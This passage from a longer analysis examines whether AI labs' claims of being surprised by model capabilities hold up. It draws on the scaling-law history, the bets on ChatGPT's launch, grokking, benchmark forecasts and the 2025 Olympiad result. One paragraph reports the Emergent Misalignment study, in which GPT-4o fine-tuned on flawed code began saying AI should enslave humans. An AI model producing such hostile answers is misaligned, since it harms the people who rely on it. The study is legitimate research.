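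Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because the men were convinced of different things. Someone can believe that more computation helps without knowing how much it helps, which is what a scaling law describes. Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he has held the same hypothesis since 2017 and that he wrote it up as "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" when GPT-1 "had just come out". GPT-1 appeared in June 2018, so the document is probably from that summer. He says the document was not specifically about language models. So Amodei, too, places the general idea in 2017 and the measurements two years later.

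Pachocki and Amodei still disagree about how widely colleagues shared the idea, and each has a reason to prefer his own version. Pachocki speaks for a company that benefits from having been right early, and Amodei is explaining why he left it. A dated copy of the 2018 document would be better evidence than either man's memory, and replies from colleagues who disagreed with it would be better still.

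OpenAI's researchers left one good record of their expectations shortly before GPT-3. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Amodei and eight colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, in which they fitted curves to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and confidently predicted that loss would keep falling in larger ones. They were openly unsure about skills, writing that they wanted to know whether lower loss would carry over to useful tasks and warning that smooth progress might hide changes in what a model could do. They compared this to an economy, whose steady growth doesn't show which inventions produced it. OpenAI announced GPT-3 four months later, so some of the ten may already have seen early results from it, but they could have written that passage without them.

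Their employer, OpenAI, then acted on the part of that view they were confident about, making GPT-3 about 117 times the size of GPT-2. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern recalls that many had expected the gains from size to shrink, and that most people, himself included, were surprised when the gains did not shrink.

### Italian, Python and JavaScript

*Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* (Matuschak, 2023) quotes a press report of Amodei's best-known claim of surprise about GPT-3, made on stage at a conference that year. According to the report, Amodei said that OpenAI found unanticipated capabilities while training GPT-3, "like speaking Italian or coding in Python", and learned from a user's tweet that the model could also make websites in JavaScript. This is the reporter's paraphrase. The passage quotes Amodei directly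 only on a different point, that "You have to deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do. The claim of surprise therefore depends on the word "unanticipated", which may not be his.

Italian is the least convincing of the three examples. In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues explain that OpenAI had filtered non-English pages out of GPT-2's training data because it doubted that a model of that size had the capacity for other languages. For the much larger GPT-3, the team therefore included more text in other languages, about 7% of the words, and tested the model's translation of French, German and Romanian. The team chose to add this text before training, so it was presumably hoping the model would learn other languages, although it may not have had Italian in mind or guessed how fluent the model would be.

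Python is a better case. In *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), a conversation from that September, Amodei says the programming "really surprised" him because the conventional wisdom was that such models could not reason. OpenAI had not tried to teach it. The staff had collected web pages, of which perhaps 0.1% to 1% turned out to be Python. The GPT-3 paper offers weak support for this account, since it reports tests of arithmetic, translation and unscrambling words but none of programming. The researchers might have left programming out because they didn't expect it, or because they were writing about language.

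The share of Python in the training data also makes the result less mysterious. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so a share of 0.1% to 1% is between 300 million and 3 billion tokens. That may be up to fifteen times the amount of Bengali in the training data for Google's PaLM, which was about 194 million tokens. A colleague who knew the Python share beforehand could reasonably have predicted that GPT-3 would be able to program to some extent. But Amodei says they found the share "when we looked through" the data, and he doesn't say whether they looked before or after they saw the model write code.

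OpenAI staff overlooked GPT-3's ability to write JavaScript rather than judging it unlikely. Anyone who knew that the model could write Python would have given JavaScript good odds if asked, because the web is full of it. Apparently nobody at OpenAI had tried getting the model to build a website. Amodei used the episode to argue that a company might create a model that is very good at cyberattacks "and not even know". The episode supports that argument equally well whether staff had overlooked the skill or thought it improbable.

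Amodei described both his confidence in scaling and his astonishment at Python to Anjney Midha, a partner at an investment firm, within a few minutes of each other. A sceptic might notice that he spoke of his foresight to Midha and of surprises at the conference, where he was warning about risk, but the conversation with Midha shows that his claims do not divide so neatly by audience.

### Expecting progress without expecting Python

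The two claims can also both be true. Suppose that in early 2020 a researcher was 95% sure that GPT-3 would beat GPT-2 on most tests, but saw only a 10% chance that it would write useful Python. Both things happened. The general improvement carried 0.07 bits of surprise, and the Python carried 3.3 bits. Years later, this researcher could truthfully say that scaling was always going to work and that the Python was amazing.

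Pachocki expresses the same two attitudes. After writing that OpenAI had internalised scaling, he calls its large training runs experiments and says that "we are sometimes surprised by their results". He gives no example, so nobody can check the statement, and it is very likely true of any laboratory. He also says that the company puts a lot of effort into making testable predictions. If it has kept those predictions, it could show which runs surprised it and by how much, as it partly did with GPT-4.

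In MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then on secondment to OpenAI, says that even with a finished model it is hard to work out why certain capabilities emerged when they did. The same article states that many of GPT-4's abilities surprised the people who made it, without attributing the claim to anyone.

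Hindsight has probably had the most effect on Amodei's claim that he foresaw the success of scaling. He recalls thinking after GPT-2 that predicting the next word was so rich a task that scaling it up "just absolutely has to work". But the January 2020 paper he wrote with colleagues treated whether lower loss would lead to useful skills as an open question. His admission of surprise about Python deserves somewhat more trust. By 2023 it was well known that language models could write code, so ordinary hindsight bias would have reduced the surprise he remembered. He also told Midha that everyone, "including me", is prone to underestimate how much scaling will improve models, which suggests that he expected gains but that they were larger than he expected.

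### Oral histories and books

Two 2025 books try to organize such memories. *The Scaling Era*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel with Gavin Leech, is an oral history that draws on Patel's interviews with leading researchers. It quotes their answers at length, but most of them are people whose ideas succeeded. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* is a journalist's account of OpenAI based on internal documents and interviews with current and former staff. Hao could compare the accounts of people who fell out with each other, so she was more likely to hear from those who lost the argument, though many sources will talk about a former employer only anonymously.

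Interviewers are more likely to learn what a team expected if they ask what it planned to do if the run failed, who argued against the run, and which experiment was scheduled next. These things leave records in calendars and messages, whereas asking "were you surprised?" invites a story. Interviewers should question colleagues separately. If three of them remember the same fallback plan in different words, the plan probably existed.

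Old interviews are often most useful for the predictions they contain. In September 2023 Amodei said the most expensive models cost about $100 million, give or take a factor of two, and predicted models costing around $1 billion in 2024 and several billion, perhaps even $10 billion, in 2025. Anyone can compare those figures with the outcome. Pachocki's essay is poor evidence of what OpenAI thought in 2017, but it is very good evidence of what its chief scientist thought in September 2026, when he wrote that the next few years would probably bring jumps in capability at least as large as those since 2023. If OpenAI reports in 2028 that such a jump surprised it, readers can check that claim against his forecast.

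### The bets on ChatGPT

Reporters have found something unusually close to numerical forecasts for ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022. In a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2023) reproduces, an employee says some staff started a betting pool on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president then announced on Twitter that it had reached a million users within five days.

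A betting pool is strong evidence of prior expectations because it records the guesses of several people, made before the outcome and with at least their pride at stake. The result was at least ten times higher than the employees had forecast.

However, the public has only people's accounts of the pool, not its records. OpenAI staff have also described a poll on Slack, their office messaging system, in which most guesses lay between 10,000 and 50,000 and colleagues dismissed a suggestion of a million as wildly optimistic. Neuron Makers mentions an internal guess in the low tens of thousands. These may be two separate contests, or one that people remember differently. If there was only one, the accounts conflict over whether someone suggested a million or nobody went above 100,000, and a screenshot would settle it.

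The outcome is not entirely certain either. In *How popular is ChatGPT?*, Korzekwa (2023) traced the figure of a million users to a tweet by Altman. Korzekwa saw no strong reason to doubt it, but noted that the statement was imprecise and that Altman had an incentive to promote the product. The president's tweet adds little evidence, because both men would have been relying on the same company's statistics.

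The launch preparations fit the low guesses. OpenAI called ChatGPT a "research preview" and held no event for it, and according to The Atlantic, many employees, some of them in safety roles, did not notice that it had come out. Nick Turley, who worked on the launch, later said he would never have chosen the week before a holiday if he had known it would be a big deal. Over the following months, the service often broke down for lack of processing power, according to Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*. Each of these facts has another possible explanation. A company may buy few servers for a free preview even if it thinks a crowd is quite likely, because it loses little by turning people away. Liam Fedus, one of the scientists involved, said that they "didn't want to oversell it", which is a reason for modest publicity whatever they expected. Still, these facts and the bets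 together make it very likely that OpenAI did not foresee the rush of users.

The poll would still not show how surprised anyone was in bits, because that depends on the probability they gave the outcome. Someone who guessed 30,000 users might have given a million a 5% chance or a 0.01% chance. The spread of the guesses shows only how much the staff disagreed about the most likely number.

The bets were mainly about popularity. Rivals complained that the technology behind ChatGPT wasn't especially new, as Khaleej Times reports, and OpenAI's engineers had spent months using it. An engineer could have predicted every answer the chatbot would give and still lost the bet, because nobody had measured how many people wanted to talk to it. ChatGPT's success is good evidence that a laboratory can misjudge public demand, but writers who cite it as proof that AI developers can't foresee what their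 models will do are confusing forecasts of popularity with forecasts of capability. Misjudging demand still matters for safety, because 100 million users will discover more of a model's hidden skills than 10,000 will.

### The forgotten experiment

The last case is a discovery reportedly made by accident, though the original paper doesn't mention this. For *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small networks at OpenAI on arithmetic in which the count starts again from zero after 96, much as a clock starts again after 12. The networks saw the answers to some of the possible problems and had to work out the rest. In the best-known example, on division, the network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps, evidently by memorising them. It remained close to chance on new ones until about step 100,000 and mastered them only near step 1,000,000. The researchers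 called this delayed success on new examples "grokking".

*Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets* presents the work as a planned study of how networks generalise from small datasets. In September 2022 the team's leader, Alethea Power, told a conference in San Francisco that it had begun by accident: "one day, we got lucky", and "by lucky, I mean forgetful". According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), a member of the team had gone on holiday without stopping a training run, and automatic tests alerted the others that the network had become accurate. In MIT Technology Review's slightly different version, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards left some experiments running for days instead of hours and were surprised by the results when they came back.

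Accounts of the discovery differ on whether one person or two left the network training, and on whether the people who noticed the result had been away or had stayed. They agree that the long run was a mistake. If it was, the team was almost certainly surprised, because a team that expected the network to improve would have run it that long on purpose.

The paper neither confirms nor refutes the story, since scientists rarely describe in print how they stumbled on a result. Much of it consists of measurements of how many examples a model needs before it can add any two numbers, which supports MIT Technology Review's report that Burda and Edwards originally wanted to find this out. The famous million-step run was deliberate, so its graph does not show the forgotten run. Power and colleagues normally stopped after 100,000 steps, and they explain in an appendix that they extended this experiment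 tenfold, and switched off a setting that speeds up generalisation, to emphasise how late the change can come.

The researchers also knew of milder precedents. They write that practitioners are used to seeing small improvements after a network has apparently stopped learning, and they cite earlier work in which test errors fell, rose and fell again. So the length of the delay was more unexpected than the late improvement itself.

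Power told the story eight months after the paper came out, when colleagues who had been there could have contradicted it, which makes it better evidence than most memories of discovery. But it is also a good anecdote, and both magazines may have relied on a version that the team had improved by retelling. Training software normally records when a run began, how long it was set to last and when it stopped. If OpenAI kept those logs, they would show whether anyone had meant the network to run for so long.

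## Whether informed outsiders expected the same capability

Even when a company keeps its logs and messages private, an investigator can find out what outsiders expected. Some outsiders have published forecasts of AI progress with dates and numbers, which few developers have done.

Sceptics of surprise claims use outsiders' forecasts to argue that if people with less information predicted a capability, the developer could have predicted it too. Defenders argue that if no outsider predicted it, the developer's surprise is easier to believe.

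A successful outside forecast means that public evidence pointed towards the result, but not that anyone at the company looked at that evidence, so it supports the sceptics' argument less than it seems to. Engineers who are busy keeping a training run going may never ask how the model will do on a law exam. One success among many forecasters is also weak evidence. If 200 people guess a benchmark score and one comes within a point, that person may just have been lucky, so the group's median forecast is more informative.

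The defenders' argument fails if the developer had private results. Suppose outsiders give a capability a 5% chance, and the developer would agree if it knew only what they know. It then tests a half-trained model and gets a score that is ten times as likely if the finished model will have the capability as if it won't. The developer's odds rise from 1:19 to 10:19, a probability of 34%. If the capability then appears, the surprise is 4.3 bits for the outsiders and 1.5 bits for the developer.

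Developers often have results before outsiders do. In the comments on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), a participant in two forecasting contests says they withdrew from a question about the MMLU exam after learning GPT-4's score "many months before the public". An OpenAI researcher wrote, in a post reproduced by Willison (2025), that people at a leading laboratory usually know what the best models can do months before anyone else.

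### A forecast of GPT-4's exam score

One of the most explicit outside forecasts is Stephen McAleese's *GPT-4 Predictions* (2023), a blog post from February 2023, a month before OpenAI released the model. McAleese started with the hardware. He supposed that OpenAI had used 2,000 to 15,000 chips for one to six months, which gave a middle estimate of 5.6 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about 18 times as many as GPT-3 had needed. He assumed 175 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, and put these into a scaling law that DeepMind had published in 2022:

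L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the floor (1.69), and DeepMind had fitted the other constants. The formula gave GPT-4 a loss of 1.87, compared with 2.00 for GPT-3. McAleese then plotted the MMLU scores of five earlier models against their losses, drew a straight line through them, and used it to predict GPT-4's score.

The line gives 78.9%, though McAleese later graded himself on 79.4%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%. He counted this as an error of 8.1%, but his figure implied that GPT-4 would get 20.6% of the questions wrong, about one and a half times the 13.6% it did get wrong. The two measures differ more near the top of the scale. A forecast of 91% for a model that scores 99% is eight points too low, but it implies nine times as many mistakes as the model makes.

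The miss also looks larger when the predicted and actual gains over the previous record are compared. The best earlier model, a specially trained version of PaLM, had scored 75.2%, so McAleese was predicting a gain of about 4 points, and the actual gain was 11.

He based his forecast on poor information. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4 had used about four times as much computation as he had assumed. He also expected a model that handled only text, because Sam Altman had said so, but GPT-4 could read images too. Outsiders often have to rely on what the developer tells them, so their forecasts aren't entirely independent of the developer.

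McAleese's forecast shows that GPT-4's general exam performance was foreseeable. OpenAI had finished training the model six months before his post, and its own advance predictions for GPT-4 used measurements that he had to guess. But the forecast doesn't show what MMLU score OpenAI's staff expected, or whether they had estimated one. No one can convert McAleese's error into bits of surprise either, because he gave a single score without a range or a probability.

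### Testing a forecasting method on the past

McAleese's figures allow a small backtest, which checks whether a method would have worked earlier, using only information available at the time. A line can be fitted to just the four models in his table that came out before PaLM (GPT-3, GPT-J, Gopher and Chinchilla). On this line, MMLU scores rise by about 2 points for each 0.01 fall in loss. At PaLM's estimated loss of 1.924, the line predicts a score of 68.0%, and PaLM scored 69.3%.

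That is a good result, but other methods do just as well. One leaves out GPT-J, a small model that barely beat guessing. Another fits an S-shaped curve, which can't go above 100%. The table shows each method applied first to PaLM and then, with PaLM added to the data, to GPT-4.

| Method | Prediction for PaLM | Prediction for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, all earlier models | 68.0% | 78.9% |
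| Straight line, without GPT-J | 71.1% | 82.9% |
| S-shaped curve, all earlier models | 68.1% | 77.3% |
| S-shaped curve, without GPT-J | 70.7% | 79.9% |
| Actual score | 69.3% | 86.4% |

All four methods come within two points of PaLM's score, so the backtest gives almost no reason to prefer one of them. Someone who already knows that GPT-4 scored 86.4% will be drawn to the straight line fitted without GPT-J, because it misses that score by only 3.5 points and there is a plausible reason to exclude such a weak model. Before GPT-4's score was known, that choice would have been hard to defend, because the same line did worst of the four on PaLM.

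The problem gets worse as the number of methods grows. If each of 20 methods independently had a 10% chance of landing within two points of the answer, there would be an 88% chance that at least one did. Real methods share data and tend to be wrong together, so the true chance would be lower, but a person who tries many and reports the best will still look far more successful than any forecaster could have been.

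A backtest can also use later knowledge without anyone noticing. The losses in McAleese's table come from DeepMind's 2022 formula, so a "forecast" of Gopher, a 2021 model, would use a formula that nobody outside DeepMind had at the time. PaLM appeared just after the formula did, so the test above is fair, but it was also easy because PaLM's loss was close to Chinchilla's. Gary Marcus argued that Claude Mythos Preview fell near the existing trend a month after the model was announced, so his argument counts as a backtest rather than a forecast.

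It is better to compare methods first and then publish a forecast of something that has not happened. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) tries this. It compares six methods on 38 existing models and selects one, partly for its results and partly because the data it needed were public. That method predicts a model's popularity rating from its release date, then its benchmark score from that rating. The paper forecast in February 2025 that the best-equipped models would succeed on 66% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, by January 2026. Epoch AI later used 82% as the Cybench figure when it graded a survey of predictions about 2025.

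Apollo Research had warned that its forecasts might be too low. It had fitted them mostly to models that improved through more pretraining, just as companies were starting to get large gains by letting models reason for longer. No backtest on the older models could have measured the effect of that change. Developers usually know about a new training method before outsiders do, so this change could have badly surprised outsiders without surprising the developer at all.

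### Why outsiders' forecasts go wrong

Benchmark scores can be hard to forecast even with good data. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues studied this problem in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. As a model grows, the probability it gives to the right answer usually rises predictably. But the model answers correctly only if that probability exceeds the probability it gives to each wrong answer, and the wrong answers' probabilities also change as the model grows.

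Suppose a model answering a multiple-choice question gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 3%, with the rest going to words that aren't among the choices. A larger model gives the right answer 4%. It gets the question right if the wrong answer stays at 3%, but not if the wrong answer rises to 5%. A forecaster who predicted the 4% exactly would still not know whether the larger model would get the question right.

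On one science benchmark, the probability of the right answer tracked computation closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers compared that probability with those of the wrong choices, the correlation was that high for only 40%. This problem remained when they used a continuous score, unlike the jumps caused by all-or-nothing scoring. They cite other work that found clearer trends in averages over dozens of benchmarks. McAleese's success with MMLU, an average over 57 subjects, therefore doesn't imply that anyone could have predicted GPT-4's score on one narrow skill.

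For recent models, outsiders often lack the data as well. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Only seven had both an estimate of training computation and a measured METR time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no computation estimate, including all of those released in 2026. Anyone repeating McAleese's exercise on those 19 would first have to guess how much computation was used to train them.

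Costa also found that 52 of the 71 substantive measurements, or 73%, came from METR's programme, so a flaw in METR's tasks could bias many forecasts in the same direction. METR has also revised its test. Based on the seven models measured on both versions, two models whose horizons differed fourfold on the old version would typically differ about 5.3-fold on the new one. If a forecast looks too low, the revision may be part of the reason. The audit is one researcher's preprint, and its percentages describe the 62 systems in its sample, not the whole field.

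### Forecasting contests and expert panels

Contests are more informative than a single blog post because they record what many people thought, often as probabilities. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned the contest that Bowman used in his "mystery box" argument. He graded the first results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). In August and September 2021, professional forecasters had predicted the best scores any AI would reach by 30 June 2022, with $5,000 in prizes for each question.

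The forecasters predicted that the record on MATH, a set of competition problems, would rise from 6.9% to 12.7%. It rose to 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. They also slightly underestimated progress on a video benchmark, but overestimated it on a test of whether image classifiers can resist deliberate attempts to fool them. The contest software limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which explains some of their overconfidence but not all of it. Steinhardt had paid a separate team about $2,500 to forecast MATH without that limit, and the 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of what that team expected for 2026.

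The forecasters' error on MATH was so large because the paper on Google's Minerva model, which raised the record from 7% to 50%, came out on the day the question closed. Had the question closed a day earlier, their forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Minerva's developers presumably already knew its score while the forecasters still thought 50% almost impossible. The contest is evidence that informed outsiders did not expect Minerva's result, but it can't establish whether Google's researchers expected it.

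Steinhardt had no registered forecasts from AI researchers to compare with the forecasters' predictions. He suspected most researchers would have done worse, because he had thought the forecasters too optimistic about MATH and considered himself more optimistic than most of his colleagues. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

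In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result, GPT-4's 86.4%, at the 66th. The professional forecasters again missed badly on MMLU, with a median forecast of 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing models would already reach 74.2%. He concluded that experts forecast well when they write down numbers and have a small incentive to be right. His low opinion of experts a year earlier had come from hallway conversations.

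An engineer who recalls that "nobody here expected this" may be remembering casual conversations. The same people might have given the result a 30% chance if someone had asked them for a careful forecast.

Steinhardt had also published the reasons for his forecast, so he could check his reasoning as well as the number he predicted. He had listed improvements that could easily add 14 points on MATH, and the score rose by 18. Most of those improvements happened, but he had forgotten that newer models would also learn from more data.

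Larger panels show the same tendency to underestimate. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* grades a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, some of them experts in their subjects and others superforecasters, generalists with strong records. On the 38 questions that had closed by mid-2025, the two groups did about equally well overall. But both underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

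The experts were only modestly surprised. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that they had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the progress that occurred on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading test. Those probabilities correspond to 2.2, 2.0 and 1.2 bits of surprise. A better language model tends to improve on all three tests, so the results are closer to one surprise than to three. A separate study by the institute found a larger forecasting error on a more dangerous subject. Most of the biosecurity experts it surveyed had not expected AI to cross one critical threshold until 2030, but it did so in early 2025.

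The next table shows that the size of outsiders' forecasting errors varies widely. The last three rows come from a survey about progress during 2025, which Epoch AI graded in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. OSWorld tests simple computer use, and FrontierMath consists of extremely hard math problems.

| Benchmark and deadline | Median or group forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
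| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | about 68% |
| MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |

The survey's forecasters predicted FrontierMath performance almost exactly but underestimated hacking performance by 20 points. Their forecasts would therefore support a developer's 2025 claim to have been surprised by its model's hacking more than a claim to have been surprised by its mathematics.

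The evidence from 2026 again points to underestimation. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviews predictions she made in mid-January. By early March, her forecast of METR's time horizon already looked clearly too conservative. She also thought AI had disproved her prediction that it could not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but on closer inspection she found the case ambiguous. A stated scoring rule might have prevented that ambiguity.

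The Forecasting Research Institute also judged in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The institute now surveys a standing panel in repeated waves. In the eighth wave, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it asked panellists to update an answer from summer 2025. Repeated answers can show when expectations changed, so an investigator could compare a developer's claim with what experts thought around the same time.

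This record makes it easier to believe developers who say they underestimated a model, because well-informed people with money or reputation at stake keep underestimating models too. But each year it also weakens the excuse that nobody could have known, because a company that has watched forecasters guess too low since 2021 has a reason to raise its own estimates.

### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

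In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, which was enough for a gold medal. Alexander Wei (not the Wei of the 2022 emergence paper) led the work. To illustrate the pace of progress, he recalled in his announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, that in 2021 his doctoral supervisor, Steinhardt, had him predict AI's progress in mathematics by July 2025. He predicted 30% on the MATH benchmark and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

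The forecast shows a researcher badly underestimating AI, but it doesn't show that the medal surprised OpenAI. Wei was a student when he made the forecast, and it was about an easier test. Minerva had passed 30% on MATH by June 2022, so he had known for three years before the Olympiad that his forecast was wrong.

His later expectations are more relevant. In an interview soon after the result, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei recalls that his colleague Noam Brown asked him about a gold medal in his first week at OpenAI, and that he thought it "really unlikely in 2025". Brown says that about two months before the contest, he offered to bet another OpenAI researcher that the model would succeed. The researcher would have taken odds of two to one against the model, which implies a chance of success below one in three, or at least 1.6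 bits of surprise. But the researcher declined to bet against the team, so there is no record of a wager. Both accounts rest on memory, Brown's of a conversation from a few months earlier at most and Wei's of one from further back.

Outsiders' forecasts were similar by then. In early 2022, two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at 8% and more than 16%, respectively. A prediction market put it at around 40% just before the announcement, down from near 85% earlier. If an OpenAI employee gave it 30% and the public gave it 40%, either the employee had not yet seen the company's private information or that information did not look encouraging.

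In the post that Willison reproduces, OpenAI's researcher wrote that the result surprised even many researchers at the company. This is plausible because the core team had only three people and the techniques were new. Most of OpenAI's staff were effectively outsiders to the project, though somewhat better informed than the public. The team members had more reason for confidence, and Wei remembers thinking they had a strong chance but not being certain.

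A person could have expected an AI to win gold and still have been surprised that a general language model did it without specialised tools. Many forecasts did not distinguish such a model from a specialised system such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes proofs that a computer can check. One forecast quoted in the discussion of OpenAI's announcement gave AlphaProof alone a 70% chance of gold. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, written before the contest, distinguished results that might cause excitement from results that would reveal something new.

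Google DeepMind then reported that its own general model had also solved five problems. The two companies were the best-informed outsiders to each other's work, and both had thought the attempt worth making. An easy exam may have helped the models. One commenter put the chance of a third problem as easy as that year's at only 8%. A forecaster who gave gold a 40% chance had to allow for a harder exam, so some of the surprise came from the questions rather than the models' abilities.

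### Asking before revealing the result

Researchers can also measure expectations directly, by asking people to predict an existing finding they have not yet seen. The economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt argued in *Predict science to improve science* (2019) that social scientists should do this routinely. Slovic and Fischhoff had found that readers who know a result tend to feel they would have expected it. Predictions collected beforehand show whether they really would have. They can also make a study that finds no effect more interesting to journals, which often consider such studies dull, by showing that experts had expected a large effect.

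AI researchers tried a version of this in 2025. For the paper *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues had trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It did this about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions.

Before publishing, the research team gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results and asked how surprising each would be. The list mixed the real findings with other plausible experiments and outcomes. The respondents rated the real findings as highly surprising, especially the model's hostility to humans and its references to Hitler.

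The mixed list reduces the effect of hindsight because respondents can't be sure which items happened. If the team had asked only about its own finding, respondents would have known the answer. But ratings of surprise are not probabilities, so nobody can convert them into bits. The respondents were also from outside OpenAI, which had built GPT-4o, so their answers are evidence that researchers in general didn't expect the finding, not that any particular developer was surprised.

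A laboratory could use the method on its own staff, including for capabilities that registered predictions don't cover. Before DALL·E was trained, nobody at OpenAI would have thought to register a probability that it could redraw a photograph of a cat as a sketch. But once one researcher had seen it do so, the company could have asked everyone else how likely they thought it was before telling them the result.

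Someone would first have to keep the result quiet for a day or two. The survey's organiser would then write, say, 16 made-up results to mix with four real ones, and check with a few uninvolved readers that the real ones don't stand out. Each employee would give a probability for each of the 20 without discussing them, and note which test results they had already seen. If 40 people took ten minutes each, they would spend less than seven hours in total.

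If the staff gave the real results an average probability of 12% and the invented ones 11%, they could hardly tell the two apart, and a claim that the real results were unexpected would be well supported. If they gave the real results 55%, the company could not honestly say that its staff hadn't expected them. The individual answers would also show how much the staff disagreed.

People who see an odd skill on such a list may suspect that it was included because a model turned out to have it, and raise their estimates. This makes the survey likely to understate surprise, so a low average estimate is stronger evidence that the skill was unexpected. But the survey can't show whether anyone had thought of the skill before seeing the list.

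As with sealed forecasts, the company would have to commit in advance to disclosing every such survey, at least to an outside body. It would also need to run the survey early, since news of a striking result spreads quickly through an office. OpenAI could have run one while the former medallists it hired were grading its model's Olympiad proofs, with three graders for each problem. It could have asked the rest of its researchers how many of the six problems they thought the model had solved.
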